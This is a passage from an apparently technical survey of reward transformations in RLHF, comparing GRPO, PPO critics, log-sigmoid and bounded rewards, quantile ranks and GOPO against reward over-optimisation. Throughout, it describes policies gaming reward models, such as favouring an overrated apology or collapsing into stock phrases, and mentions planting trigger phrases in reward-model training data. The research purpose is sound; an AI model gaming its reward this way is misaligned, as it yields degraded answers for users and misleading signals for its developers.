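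An outlier can still distort the update by changing the advantages of the other responses. A typical group from the example that includes the apology might have four vague answers, three good answers and one apology. The average score is 1.125, above the good answer's score of 1, so the advantages are −0.59 for the vague answers, −0.07 for the good ones and 2.57 for the apology. GRPO would make the good answer slightly less probable. After a sigmoid the advantages are −0.88, 0.48 and 2.05, so GRPO would make the good answer more probable, though it would still favour the apology much more. This change comes from the sigmoid's curvature and not its limited range, because squeezing the raw scores into the same range with an affine transformation would leave the advantages unchanged.

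Standardising caps the advantage, but it magnifies small differences. If seven responses score 0 and one scores 0.001, the higher-scoring one also gets an advantage of 2.65. *ViRA* (2026) proves the same for costs: if one response in a group of $G$ has a higher cost than the rest, its advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$ however small the difference. If such differences are mostly noise in the reward model, GRPO turns that noise into a full-size update.

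*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that standardising rewards within a group can make training fail. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based game. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the variation in reward came from the bonus, so standardising magnified it. Training runs with bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages of 7 to 9, and all ended with success rates of 1% or less. (The advantages could exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ because the code pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts before standardising.) Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of agents trained without the bonus. The experiments did not use a learned reward model, but the arithmetic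 would be the same for one that scored a group of responses almost equally.

With groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so GRPO uses only the order. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) prove this in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* and also work out which policies GRPO would settle on, ignoring the limit on the size of each update. For large groups, dividing the advantages by $s$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight $\beta$ by $s$. Both $s$ and the effective penalty shrink as the policy concentrates on fewer responses.

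The policy GRPO settles on therefore differs from the exponential tilt. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.01 higher. With $\beta = 0.04$, tilting gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 56%. By Vojnovic and Yun's formula for large groups, GRPO would eventually give it more than 99.9%, and would do the same for a gap of 10. Real training runs usually stop well before that, but the example shows that scaling rewards down does not reduce how far GRPO shifts probability towards the higher-scoring answer.

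### PPO and the critic

PPO does not standardise rewards by itself. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward model's score and treats the result as the total reward, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) describe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. The advantage is roughly the total reward minus the critic's estimate of it.

Developers train the critic by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and the reward the response received. If every score rises by 10, an ideal critic's estimates also rise by 10 and the advantages don't change, but a real critic takes time to learn the new level. Until it does, nearly every response scores higher than the critic estimated. If every score doubles, the errors double and the squared errors quadruple, but the KL penalty doesn't change.

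The critic also responds to differences in spread between prompts. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show that for a simple linear critic, the expected squared size of the gradient from a prompt is proportional to

$$\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate and $R$ is the reward. As the estimate improves, the first term shrinks and the variance dominates. A prompt whose rewards are spread ten times as widely as another's then contributes a hundred times as much to this quantity. In a 9-billion-parameter model trained on coding problems, prompts with more variable rewards did tend to produce larger critic gradients, and the pattern grew stronger later in training. Weighting each prompt's loss by the inverse of its standard deviation removed most of it. Together with two other changes, this improved the best validation score over ordinary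 PPO by 15% on coding, 2% on mathematics and 9% on search questions, although each figure comes from a single run per method.

There is less evidence on how much it matters if every reward is multiplied by the same factor. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026), multiplying the reward by 100 lowered PPO's payoff for every random seed, but the experiment used a small trading game with a known solution, not a language model. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), however, reports that the Adam optimiser cancelled out much of the difference in scale in Atari games. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so doubling the whole gradient has little effect on the step. It cannot correct an imbalance between prompts in the same batch, or between the reward and the KL penalty, because their contributions are all part of the same gradient.

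Many implementations therefore normalise the scores first. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code subtracts the mean from the reward, divides by the standard deviation, and only then subtracts the KL penalty. If the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, applying the same affine transformation to the scores for all prompts makes no difference, and $\beta$ sets how many standard deviations of reward offset one unit of KL. If the code instead standardises only the advantages, after subtracting the penalty, the balance between reward and penalty still depends on the reward's original units. Lambert notes that most modern implementations keep the penalty weight fixed during training, so they will not correct for a change in the reward's scale.

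### How a transformation moves effort between prompts

Under the tilting formula, an affine transformation shared by all prompts changes only how far the policy moves for a given $\beta$. A curved transformation also changes which prompts improve most. Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely answers, which score 0 and 1 on the first prompt and 3 and 5 on the second. With raw scores and $\beta = 1$, the better answer reaches a probability of 73% on the first prompt and 88% on the second. Applying a sigmoid to the scores reduces the gaps from 1 and 2 to 0.231 and 0.041. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.231 restores the 73% on the first prompt but gives only 54% on the second, and no single $\beta$ restores both.

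Wang and colleagues regard this shift as an advantage because improving a poor response usually matters more than polishing a good one. But the shift helps only if the second prompt's scores are higher because its answers are better, and not just because of its undetermined constant $C(x)$.

Researchers training agents to play video games met a similar problem when they clipped rewards to a fixed range to stabilise training. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every non-zero reward is larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) had already proposed rescaling the value estimates to a standard range throughout training instead of clipping rewards.

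How much weight GRPO gives each prompt depends on which standard deviation it divides by. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that dividing by each group's own standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to the same total for every prompt, while dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch makes a prompt's total proportional to the variance of its rewards. Using one value for the batch therefore gives little weight to prompts where all the responses score about the same. This is sensible if small differences are unreliable, but it lets a few prompts with extreme scores dominate the update.

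### Comparing reward scales fairly

In the three-response example, most of the sigmoid's apparent benefit at $\beta = 1$ comes from the policy barely moving. Its KL divergence was 0.007, compared with 2.58 for the raw scores. Raising $\beta$ to about 7.1 with the raw scores also gives a divergence of 0.007, and the apology's share is then 2.1%, not much worse than the sigmoid's 1.5%. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.0585 with the sigmoid raises the divergence to 2.58 and the apology's share to 65%, close to the 69% for the raw scores.

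A comparison at the same $\beta$ is therefore weak evidence that one reward is harder to exploit than another. Researchers need to compare policies at equal KL divergence or retune $\beta$ for each reward. Wang and colleagues trained policies with several values of $\beta$ for each version of the reward. To cover the same range of divergences on a helpfulness task, they needed values from about 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw reward and from about 0.02 to 0.14 for their transformed reward. If they had reused the raw reward's values, the transformed reward would have looked safer partly because the policy stayed closer to the reference policy.

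*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same design to compare two algorithms. It varies the penalty weight and plots final reward against KL divergence. The two algorithms' curves are nearly the same.

Comparing methods after the same number of training steps can mean comparing policies at different distances from the reference. With groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 in the rank-based method of Choi and colleagues and 1 in GRPO, so the rank-based method takes larger steps. They report that its KL divergence rises faster as a result. Some of the difference in win rates at the same step may therefore come from the larger steps.

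Comparing two rewards at a single, equal KL divergence can still miss a difference between them, because the policy may do best at a different divergence under each. In the example, the good answer's share starts at 49%. As $\beta$ falls, the raw scores raise it to at most 55%, near $\beta = 2.6$, before the apology displaces it. The sigmoid raises it to 75%, near $\beta = 0.13$. The sigmoid does more than slow the exploitation here, because it also changes the relative sizes of the gaps between answers. With the raw scores, the apology's lead over the good answer is five times the good answer's lead over the vague one, but after the sigmoid the two leads are almost equal. The policy can therefore learn to prefer the good answer well before the apology becomes common.

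This benefit depends on the apology having an extreme score. If it scored 1.5 instead of 6, the good answer's share would peak at 88% with the raw scores and at 90% with the sigmoid. Retuning $\beta$ would then do nearly as well as transforming the reward, so it matters a great deal whether reward models tend to give the responses they overrate extreme scores or scores that are only slightly too high.

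## The view that rewards should be bounded

Supporters of a bounded reward argue that scores stop tracking quality above some level, so the policy should earn very little by raising them further. There is some evidence that high scores are less reliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small language model on several versions of the same reward. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge how often the trained policy's responses beat the starting model's. For four versions, including the raw reward, this win rate began to fall once the proxy reward passed about 6. The judged win rate at first agreed with the one the reward model predicted, but it dropped suddenly once the predicted rate exceeded 80%. Wang and colleagues checked a small reward model's scores against a larger one's and found that a saturating curve reduced over-optimisation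 most clearly among high-scoring responses.

There are also reasons to expect this, since large score gaps are hard to estimate and equal gaps are not necessarily equally valuable. Raising a response's win rate against a reference answer from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 points to its score, and so does raising it from 90% to 98.8%. If the reference answer is already good, most people would care much more about the first improvement.

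### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues derive a specific curve from a statement of what training is for. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The aim is then to sample from the reference policy's responses, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's probability by its chance of being good. With an exponent to control the strength of this reweighting, the target is

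$$\pi^{\text{target}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{good} \mid y)^{1/\beta}$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ by $e^{u(y)/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward used in training. The two policies are the same if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that probability is the logistic function of the difference between the response's score and the reference response's score, so

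$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

This is the log-sigmoid-centred reward. Take the earlier example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the raw scores multiply the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while the transformed scores multiply it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factors are about 11 billion for the raw scores and 1.09 for the transformed scores.

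The reference response determines where the curve levels off. If its score is too low, the reward saturates before the policy has learned much. If its score is too high, nearly all responses fall on the almost straight part of the curve, and the transformation has little effect. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, their reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to each prompt.

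They tested the idea with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using reward models with 220 million parameters trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a prompted PaLM 2 model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every level of KL divergence in both evaluations. Policies trained on it also relied less on the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

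This result is the best evidence for a saturating reward, because a policy that had simply moved less would not produce it. Some of the gain may still have come from improving responses to different prompts. When Wang and colleagues compared policies with similar KL divergence, the policy trained on the transformed reward had fewer very high scores but also fewer very low ones. The transformation had to subtract a reference score specific to each prompt. With a fixed reference score of zero, the log-sigmoid function did worse than the raw reward, as one would expect if the level of the scores for each prompt is arbitrary.

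The transformation also helps when developers want a response to do well on two criteria. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second response's very high harmlessness score makes up for its mediocre helpfulness. If the two judgements are independent, the responses have an 81% and a 45% chance of beating the reference on both criteria, and adding the log-sigmoid rewards ranks them by these probabilities. This can change the order of responses, so it improved best-of-N as well. Transforming a single reward cannot improve best-of-N because it leaves the order unchanged.

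### Preference as Reward

The log-sigmoid function has an upper limit but no lower one. Fu and colleagues propose a reward with both, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR). It is the logistic function of the score difference, without the logarithm, averaged over $M$ responses sampled from the reference policy:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

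According to the reward model, this is the probability that the response would beat one from the reference policy.

The design follows two principles. The reward should be bounded, and it should grow quickly at first and then level off gradually. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so its score differences start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

| Score minus reference score | Log-sigmoid reward | Sigmoid reward |
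|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6.00 | 0.002 |
| −3 | −3.05 | 0.047 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.953 |
| 6 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

The two curves have similar shapes at high scores but very different shapes at low scores. Improving a response from −6 to −3 raises the log-sigmoid reward by almost 3 points but the PAR reward by less than 0.05, which is no more than PAR gives for moving from 3 to 6. PAR therefore gives the policy little incentive to improve its worst responses.

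Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit of a bound mainly to its effect on PPO's critic. Large rewards make the returns that the critic has to predict more variable. Poor predictions then produce erratic advantages and overly aggressive updates. In their training runs, the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR than with the raw reward.

Their theorem on this point adds little. It states that if the reward at each token lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted return is at most

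$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the limit is a million, and with $\gamma = 1$, the value listed for PPO in the January 2026 version of the paper, there is no limit. A simpler fact supports the explanation better: a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. But that applies to any reward scaled to this range, whatever the shape of the curve.

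A further theorem is meant to justify the sigmoid in particular. Among all rewards whose expected value equals the sigmoid of the score difference, the sigmoid itself gives the least noisy policy gradient. In effect, using the predicted probability of winning as the reward is less noisy than tossing a coin with that probability. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't compare the sigmoid with curves that have other expected values.

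### The best shape for a bounded reward

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a better argument for something like a sigmoid. In its model, a designer can choose any reward between 0 and $B$, and the policy then moves to its optimum under the KL penalty. The designer maximises users' average utility under the resulting policy by setting a threshold $m$ and giving $B$ to every response with utility above it and 0 to every response with utility below it.

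The optimal reward gives the largest possible boost, a factor of $e^{B/\beta}$, to every response that would raise the average utility and no boost to the rest. The threshold $m$ therefore equals the trained policy's average utility, which differs between prompts. Because a hard threshold is sensitive to small errors near $m$, Wang, Lin and colleagues smooth it into $B\,\sigma(\alpha(r-m))$, where $\alpha$ sets the steepness. This has the same form as PAR with a single reference response, except that it is centred on $m$.

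The proof assumes that the designer knows the users' true utility, so the method can go wrong if the designer has only a flawed reward model. In the earlier example, the scores were 0 for the vague answer, 1 for the good answer and 6 for the apology. When $B/\beta$ is below about 2.3, the calculated threshold is below 1, so the good answer and the apology both receive a reward of $B$. At the top of that range, the good answer's share reaches 89% and the apology's is only 1.8%. When $B/\beta$ is above about 2.3, the threshold exceeds 1 and only the apology is rewarded.

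If the designer had instead fixed the threshold at 0.5, even a negligible KL penalty would leave the good answer at 98% and the apology at 2%. This is because a hard threshold gives all responses above it the same reward, whereas a sigmoid always gives the apology slightly more. For the same reason, however, a hard threshold does not train the policy to favour an excellent answer over an acceptable one.

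This drawback seems to matter in practice. Wang, Lin and colleagues used the reward to steer a language model's choice of words as it wrote, without retraining it. On one dataset, simply capping the reward lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96 with one steering method and raised it from 3.26 to 3.29 with another. Their smoothed threshold reached 3.37 and 3.40 with the same two methods. The reward model that guided the writing also produced these scores, so they cannot be used to detect exploitation. GPT-4, as an outside judge, rated the responses at least as good as those from the unmodified reward in about 67% of comparisons across all their settings, but that figure includes ties.

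### Experiments with PAR

Fu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained it with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples and compared PAR with the raw reward and seven alternatives. Three of the alternatives change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length, and Reg penalises large scores during reward-model training. The other four transform the scores. They are the log-sigmoid reward, standardisation by a running mean and standard deviation, clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean, and min–max rescaling, which maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1.

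The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the policy that had the highest win rate on a separate test set during the epoch.

| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reg | 0.0% | 69.4% |
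| Standardisation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of the epoch, the policy trained on the raw reward had collapsed. When asked to help with slides about computer chips in aerospace and defence, its response included "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". The policy trained with PAR showed no sign of collapse and had the highest final win rate.

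The methods differed much less at their best checkpoints. All nine peaked at between 69% and 72%, with PAR slightly below the raw reward. PAR's final policy scored higher than its supposedly best checkpoint, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance. Instead, it keeps the policy good for longer, so developers can stop training at almost any time. This is an advantage if they lack a reliable judge to detect when quality has peaked.

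In other runs that tested the two principles, capping the raw reward at a fixed ceiling reduced over-optimisation, and a lower ceiling reduced it more. Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, so a policy that raises its scores also raises the ceiling. The log-sigmoid reward may have failed late in training because it has no lower limit, so a few bad responses could still produce large negative rewards for the critic to predict.

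To test the principle of fast early growth, Fu and colleagues tried several curves of similar shape. Curves applied to the difference from a reference score did better than curves applied to the score itself. With a steeper sigmoid centred 3 points above the reference, the policy learned slowly and later exploited the reward. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the curve's slow start and abrupt levelling off. But the curve is also steepest at a score difference of 3, where its slope is 0.75 and PAR's is 0.045. It therefore gave the policy an incentive to seek the high scores that PAR discounts, so the test does not show that the slow start caused the problems.

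One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, but using none worked much worse, which is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found for the log-sigmoid reward. PAR also kept a high win rate on HH-RLHF, another dataset of conversations. In the latest version of the paper, Fu and colleagues extend the tests to four base models and to A2C, another algorithm with a critic, and add a human check.

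### Weaker optimisation or a better reward

One objection is that PAR may just optimise the reward less strongly. Fu and colleagues' experiments give this some support. With the raw reward, raising the KL weight $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate, much as lowering the reward ceiling did. The default weight was only 0.005, so the raw-reward run that ended with a 0.1% win rate had a very light penalty. Under both PAR and min–max rescaling, the proxy reward never exceeded about 6, the level at which the other policies began to deteriorate.

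The bound itself explains little of PAR's benefit at this weight. PAR's range is 1, so the optimal policy could still multiply the odds of one response over another by up to $e^{200}$. In the three-response example, it would choose the apology almost every time. If the reward model had errors like this, PAR must have helped by slowing the approach to the optimum. Fu and colleagues agree that exploitation is unavoidable if training continues long enough.

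The result for min–max rescaling is the hardest to reconcile with the argument for a curve. At any moment, min–max rescaling and standardisation are both affine transformations of the raw score, so they differ only in how much they shrink it. Among 33,000 normally distributed scores, the highest and lowest are typically about eight standard deviations apart, so min–max rescaling would have roughly the same effect on the optimal policy as standardising the scores and making $\beta$ eight times as large. It also gives the critic much smaller numbers to predict. Standardisation ended at 0.03% and min–max rescaling at 67.0%, while PAR's curve added less than 4 points to that. The running statistics change during training, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the benefit seems to have been available without saturation.

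Fu and colleagues' best reply is the run they extended to two epochs, in which min–max rescaling and WARM deteriorated but PAR kept its high win rate. With min–max rescaling, unlike PAR, a single extreme score can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. But the run used only one penalty weight, so it does not show that PAR would beat a well-chosen $\beta$. Fu and colleagues also report no comparison between PAR and the other methods at equal KL divergence.

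Slower optimisation may be acceptable if it is selective. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. The time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward to the power $-1/3$. This holds for actual quality as well as for the proxy.

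Suppose every prompt has two equally likely responses, one scoring 1 point below the reference and the other 1 point above it. The sigmoid reduces the reward variance from 1 to 0.053, which raises this minimum time by a factor of 2.7. If the responses instead score 4 and 6 points above the reference, the variance falls to 0.00006 and the factor is about 25. A larger KL penalty does not distinguish between low and high scores like this. Slower learning at high scores is desirable if those scores are mostly errors, but if some of the responses are really better, the policy will be slow to learn them too. The equal-KL results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the tradeoff was worthwhile for the log-sigmoid reward, at least with their small reward models.

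GRPO allows a separate test of the curve because it has no critic and is unaffected by affine transformations of the reward. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs, PAR did only slightly better than the raw reward, and only late in training. They saw no reward hacking even with the raw reward, which they attribute to the absence of a critic. But GRPO also standardises rewards within each group of five, which caps every advantage at 2 even without PAR.

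In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO that has no critic and does not divide by the standard deviation, which removes the cap. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on Bradley–Terry rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, but the policy's score on a clinical counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. On a creative-writing benchmark, its score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

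An unstable critic therefore cannot fully explain over-optimisation. It may still explain why Fu and colleagues' PPO runs collapsed so completely, since the decline was much milder without a critic. However, the models and tasks differed too much to be sure.

Baldo and colleagues kept the curve but, every five steps, had another language model look for undesirable habits that the reward seemed to encourage and write penalties for them. A response with such a habit could then score lower than one without it. This raised the peak scores on the two benchmarks to 3.92 and 62.1, whereas PAR did not raise peak scores in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

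## The view that only the ranking should be used

A bounded reward still depends on the gaps between raw scores, because the bounding curve takes them as input. Supporters of rank-based methods would discard these gaps. Choi and colleagues argue that since most reward models learn from comparisons, they should be used only to compare responses. Distortions in the scores then don't affect the result, as long as the reward model orders the responses correctly.

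Training requires rewards or advantages, so a rank-based method has to compute them from the ranks. InfAlign compares each response with a fixed sample from the reference policy, while Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) compares it with the other responses in its training group. This difference matters more as the policy improves.

### The quantile transform

In InfAlign, Balashankar and colleagues replace a response's score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats. A tie counts as half a win:

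$$q(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

They call this a calibrated reward, although it involves no human ratings. Before training, they draw 100 responses to each prompt from the reference policy and score them. The estimated quantile of a new response is the share of those 100 that score lower. Their error bound implies that, with 95% probability, the estimate is within 0.14 of the true quantile for every possible response to the prompt.

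If no two responses tie, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are uniformly distributed. A response has a quantile of at most 0.3 exactly when its score is in the lowest 30% of the reference policy's scores, and the reference policy produces such responses 30% of the time. The same holds for any other quantile. Changing the reward model can change a response's quantile, but not the distribution of quantiles.

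The average quantile of a policy's responses is its win rate against the reference policy, as measured by the reward model. Training on the quantile with a KL penalty therefore trades win rate directly against divergence. Because the reference policy's quantiles are always uniform, this tradeoff is the same for every prompt and every reward model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy wins 90% of the time at a KL divergence of 1.30.

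Using $\log q$ as the reward with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$ gives the same policy as best-of-N. The best of N samples has density $N u^{N-1}$ at quantile $u$, because all N fall below $u$ with probability $u^N$. Training on $\log q$ is called best-of-N distillation, because the policy learns to produce in one attempt what best-of-N would select from N. Best-of-9 also wins 90% of the time, at a divergence of 1.31, so in this range it hardly matters whether the reward is $q$ or its logarithm.

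The quantile transform estimates a response's quantile using PAR's formula, but with a step function in place of the sigmoid. The step function is 1 if the response scores higher than the reference response and 0 if it scores lower. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the quantile's curve adapts to the spread of the reference scores. If those scores are normally distributed, moving from the mean to a tenth of a standard deviation above it raises the quantile by 0.040, while moving from two standard deviations above the mean to three raises it by only 0.021.

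In the earlier example with a vague answer, a good answer and a pointless apology, the quantiles are 0.25, 0.745 and 0.995. The apology's lead over the good answer is about half the good answer's lead over the vague one. As $\beta$ falls, the good answer's share peaks at 87%, near $\beta = 0.16$, before the apology displaces it. The peak was 55% with the raw scores and 75% with the sigmoid. It would still be 87% if the apology's raw score were 1.5 or 6,000 instead of 6. The apology's lead is small because the gap between two quantiles depends on how often the reference policy produces responses at or between those ranks, and apologies are rare. This helps when the reward model overrates something unusual, but it does not remove the error. At $\beta = 0.05$, the apology's share is 75%.

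When the quantile is estimated from 100 samples, a response that beats all 100 gets the maximum reward of 1, and the policy gains nothing by raising that response's score further. A policy that always produced responses from the top 1% would have a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least $\log 100$, or about 4.6, so this limit matters mainly for policies that have moved far from the reference.

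### Results for InfAlign

Balashankar and colleagues designed InfAlign to address a mismatch between how models are trained and how they are used, rather than over-optimisation. Developers often sample several responses from a trained model and keep the best, but train the model as if they would use every response. If only the best of four matters, training should concentrate on the top of the quantile range, so InfAlign applies a further function to the quantile $q$, such as $e^{10q}$. If an attacker samples repeatedly and keeps the most harmful response, training should concentrate on the bottom, which calls for a function such as $-e^{-10q}$. Because the starting distribution of quantiles is always uniform, the researchers can choose the function by calculation, without training any models.

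They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarising Reddit posts. They evaluated the results with a reward model built on a larger PaLM 2, which agrees with human preferences about 77% of the time. Compared with the best existing method, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries. For harmlessness, the win rate based on each model's worst of four responses was up to 5% higher. Without the further function, the quantile transform gave higher ordinary win rates at the same KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best methods on summaries.

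Comparing policies at equal divergence makes these results more informative than most. But the 3–8% gains come from matching training to how developers will use the model, so they don't show that ranks are harder to exploit. The judge also learned from the same preference datasets as the reward model, so it may have missed errors the two shared.

In an appendix, Balashankar and colleagues tested reward hacking more directly by inserting a phrase at the start of the preferred responses in the reward model's training data. They used "Sure" for helpfulness and a stock refusal for harmlessness. In the test data they added the phrase to the rejected responses instead, so a reward model that relied on it would choose wrongly. The calibrated reward models kept higher accuracy than the uncalibrated ones.

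The quantile transform probably does not explain this result, because an exact quantile preserves the order of any two responses to the same prompt and so cannot turn a wrong choice into a right one. The improvement may have come from how the calibrated scores were estimated or fitted. The test also involved no policy training, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a policy searches for high rewards.

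They also plotted score against rank for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and took departures from a straight line as evidence that the reward model was miscalibrated. The plots show that the scores are unevenly spaced and that the spacing varies between prompts. True quality could be unevenly spaced too, so this isn't evidence that the scores are wrong.

### Ranks within a training group

GOPO keeps the GRPO algorithm but changes the advantage. If $\rho(i)$ is the rank of response $i$ in its group of $G$, with 1 for the highest reward, then

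$$A_i = 2 - \big(\rho(i)-1\big)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

A group of four with rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 5.00 shows what this does.

| Reward | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.57 | 1.73 |
| GOPO advantage | −2.00 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

GRPO treats the three lower responses as almost equal and makes all of them less probable. GOPO separates them widely and makes the response with a reward of 1.02 more probable. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether reward differences of 0.01 reflect real differences in quality. The top response's advantage rises from 1.73 under GRPO to 2 under GOPO, but all of GOPO's advantages are larger in magnitude. If they were rescaled to have the same mean square as GRPO's, the top response's advantage would be 1.34.

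Ranks help most when an outlier distorts the other advantages. In the earlier group of four vague answers, three good answers and an apology, GRPO gave the good answers an advantage of −0.07. If tied responses share their average rank, GOPO gives the good answers 0.86, the vague answers −1.14 and the apology 2. GOPO therefore makes the good answers more probable, as it should, but it still reinforces the apology most.

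Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, hold general conversations and follow instructions. They used groups of eight responses and existing reward models. For summaries and conversations, GPT-5 compared a GOPO response with a GRPO response from the same training step on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The response that won on most of the five criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rates for the largest model at a sampling temperature of 0.5.

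| Training step | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 150 | 175 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 52% | 58% | 57% | 58% | 59% | 57% | 59% | 54% |
| Conversation | 54% | 46% | 56% | 53% | 54% | 47% | 55% | 56% |

GOPO had a modest but fairly steady advantage on summaries, with an average win rate of about 57%, and a smaller, less reliable advantage in conversation. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its win rate on summaries was 60% after 30% of training, 46% after 90% and 54% at the end.

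### Whether GOPO reduces over-optimisation

These comparisons don't measure over-optimisation. GPT-5 compared the two trained policies with each other and not with the starting model, so both could have deteriorated without any change in the win rate. The policies had also moved different distances, because GOPO's larger steps make its KL divergence rise faster. Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the gradient is proportional to the average squared advantage. The ratio of GOPO's variance to GRPO's is then

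$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

This is 2.2 for groups of four, 1.7 for groups of eight and 1.3 for very large groups. For the two larger models, training stopped when GOPO had used up a fixed KL budget, and GRPO stopped at the same step with some of that budget left.

Another of their results allows a better comparison, at equal proxy reward. GOPO reached GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts in roughly half the steps. At that point, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's responses to those of the final GRPO policy in 50–53% of comparisons, depending on the model and task, so the judged quality was nearly equal too. If ranks made the reward harder to exploit, one would expect better responses at the same proxy reward. GOPO instead seems to follow much the same path as GRPO, only faster. That saves computing time, but a higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$ might give GRPO a similar speed-up. A simple check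 would be to multiply GOPO's advantages by 0.76, which would make their average square equal to GRPO's.

The results on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, are more favourable to GOPO. In this test, a program checks requirements such as avoiding commas or staying within a word limit. GOPO's best checkpoints scored higher than GRPO's at every sampling temperature and came earlier in training. This suggests that GOPO reaches a higher peak as well as improving faster, though only for the smallest model.

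Group ranks may also give less protection than the quantile transform late in training. The quantile transform compares responses with a fixed sample, so its rewards crowd together near 1 as the policy improves, which weakens the incentive to raise scores further. GOPO compares responses with others from the current policy. The top-ranked of eight responses always gets an advantage of 2, even after higher scores have stopped meaning better responses. Only the KL penalty, the limits on each update and the end of training then restrain further optimisation.

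### Decomposing a rating into thresholds

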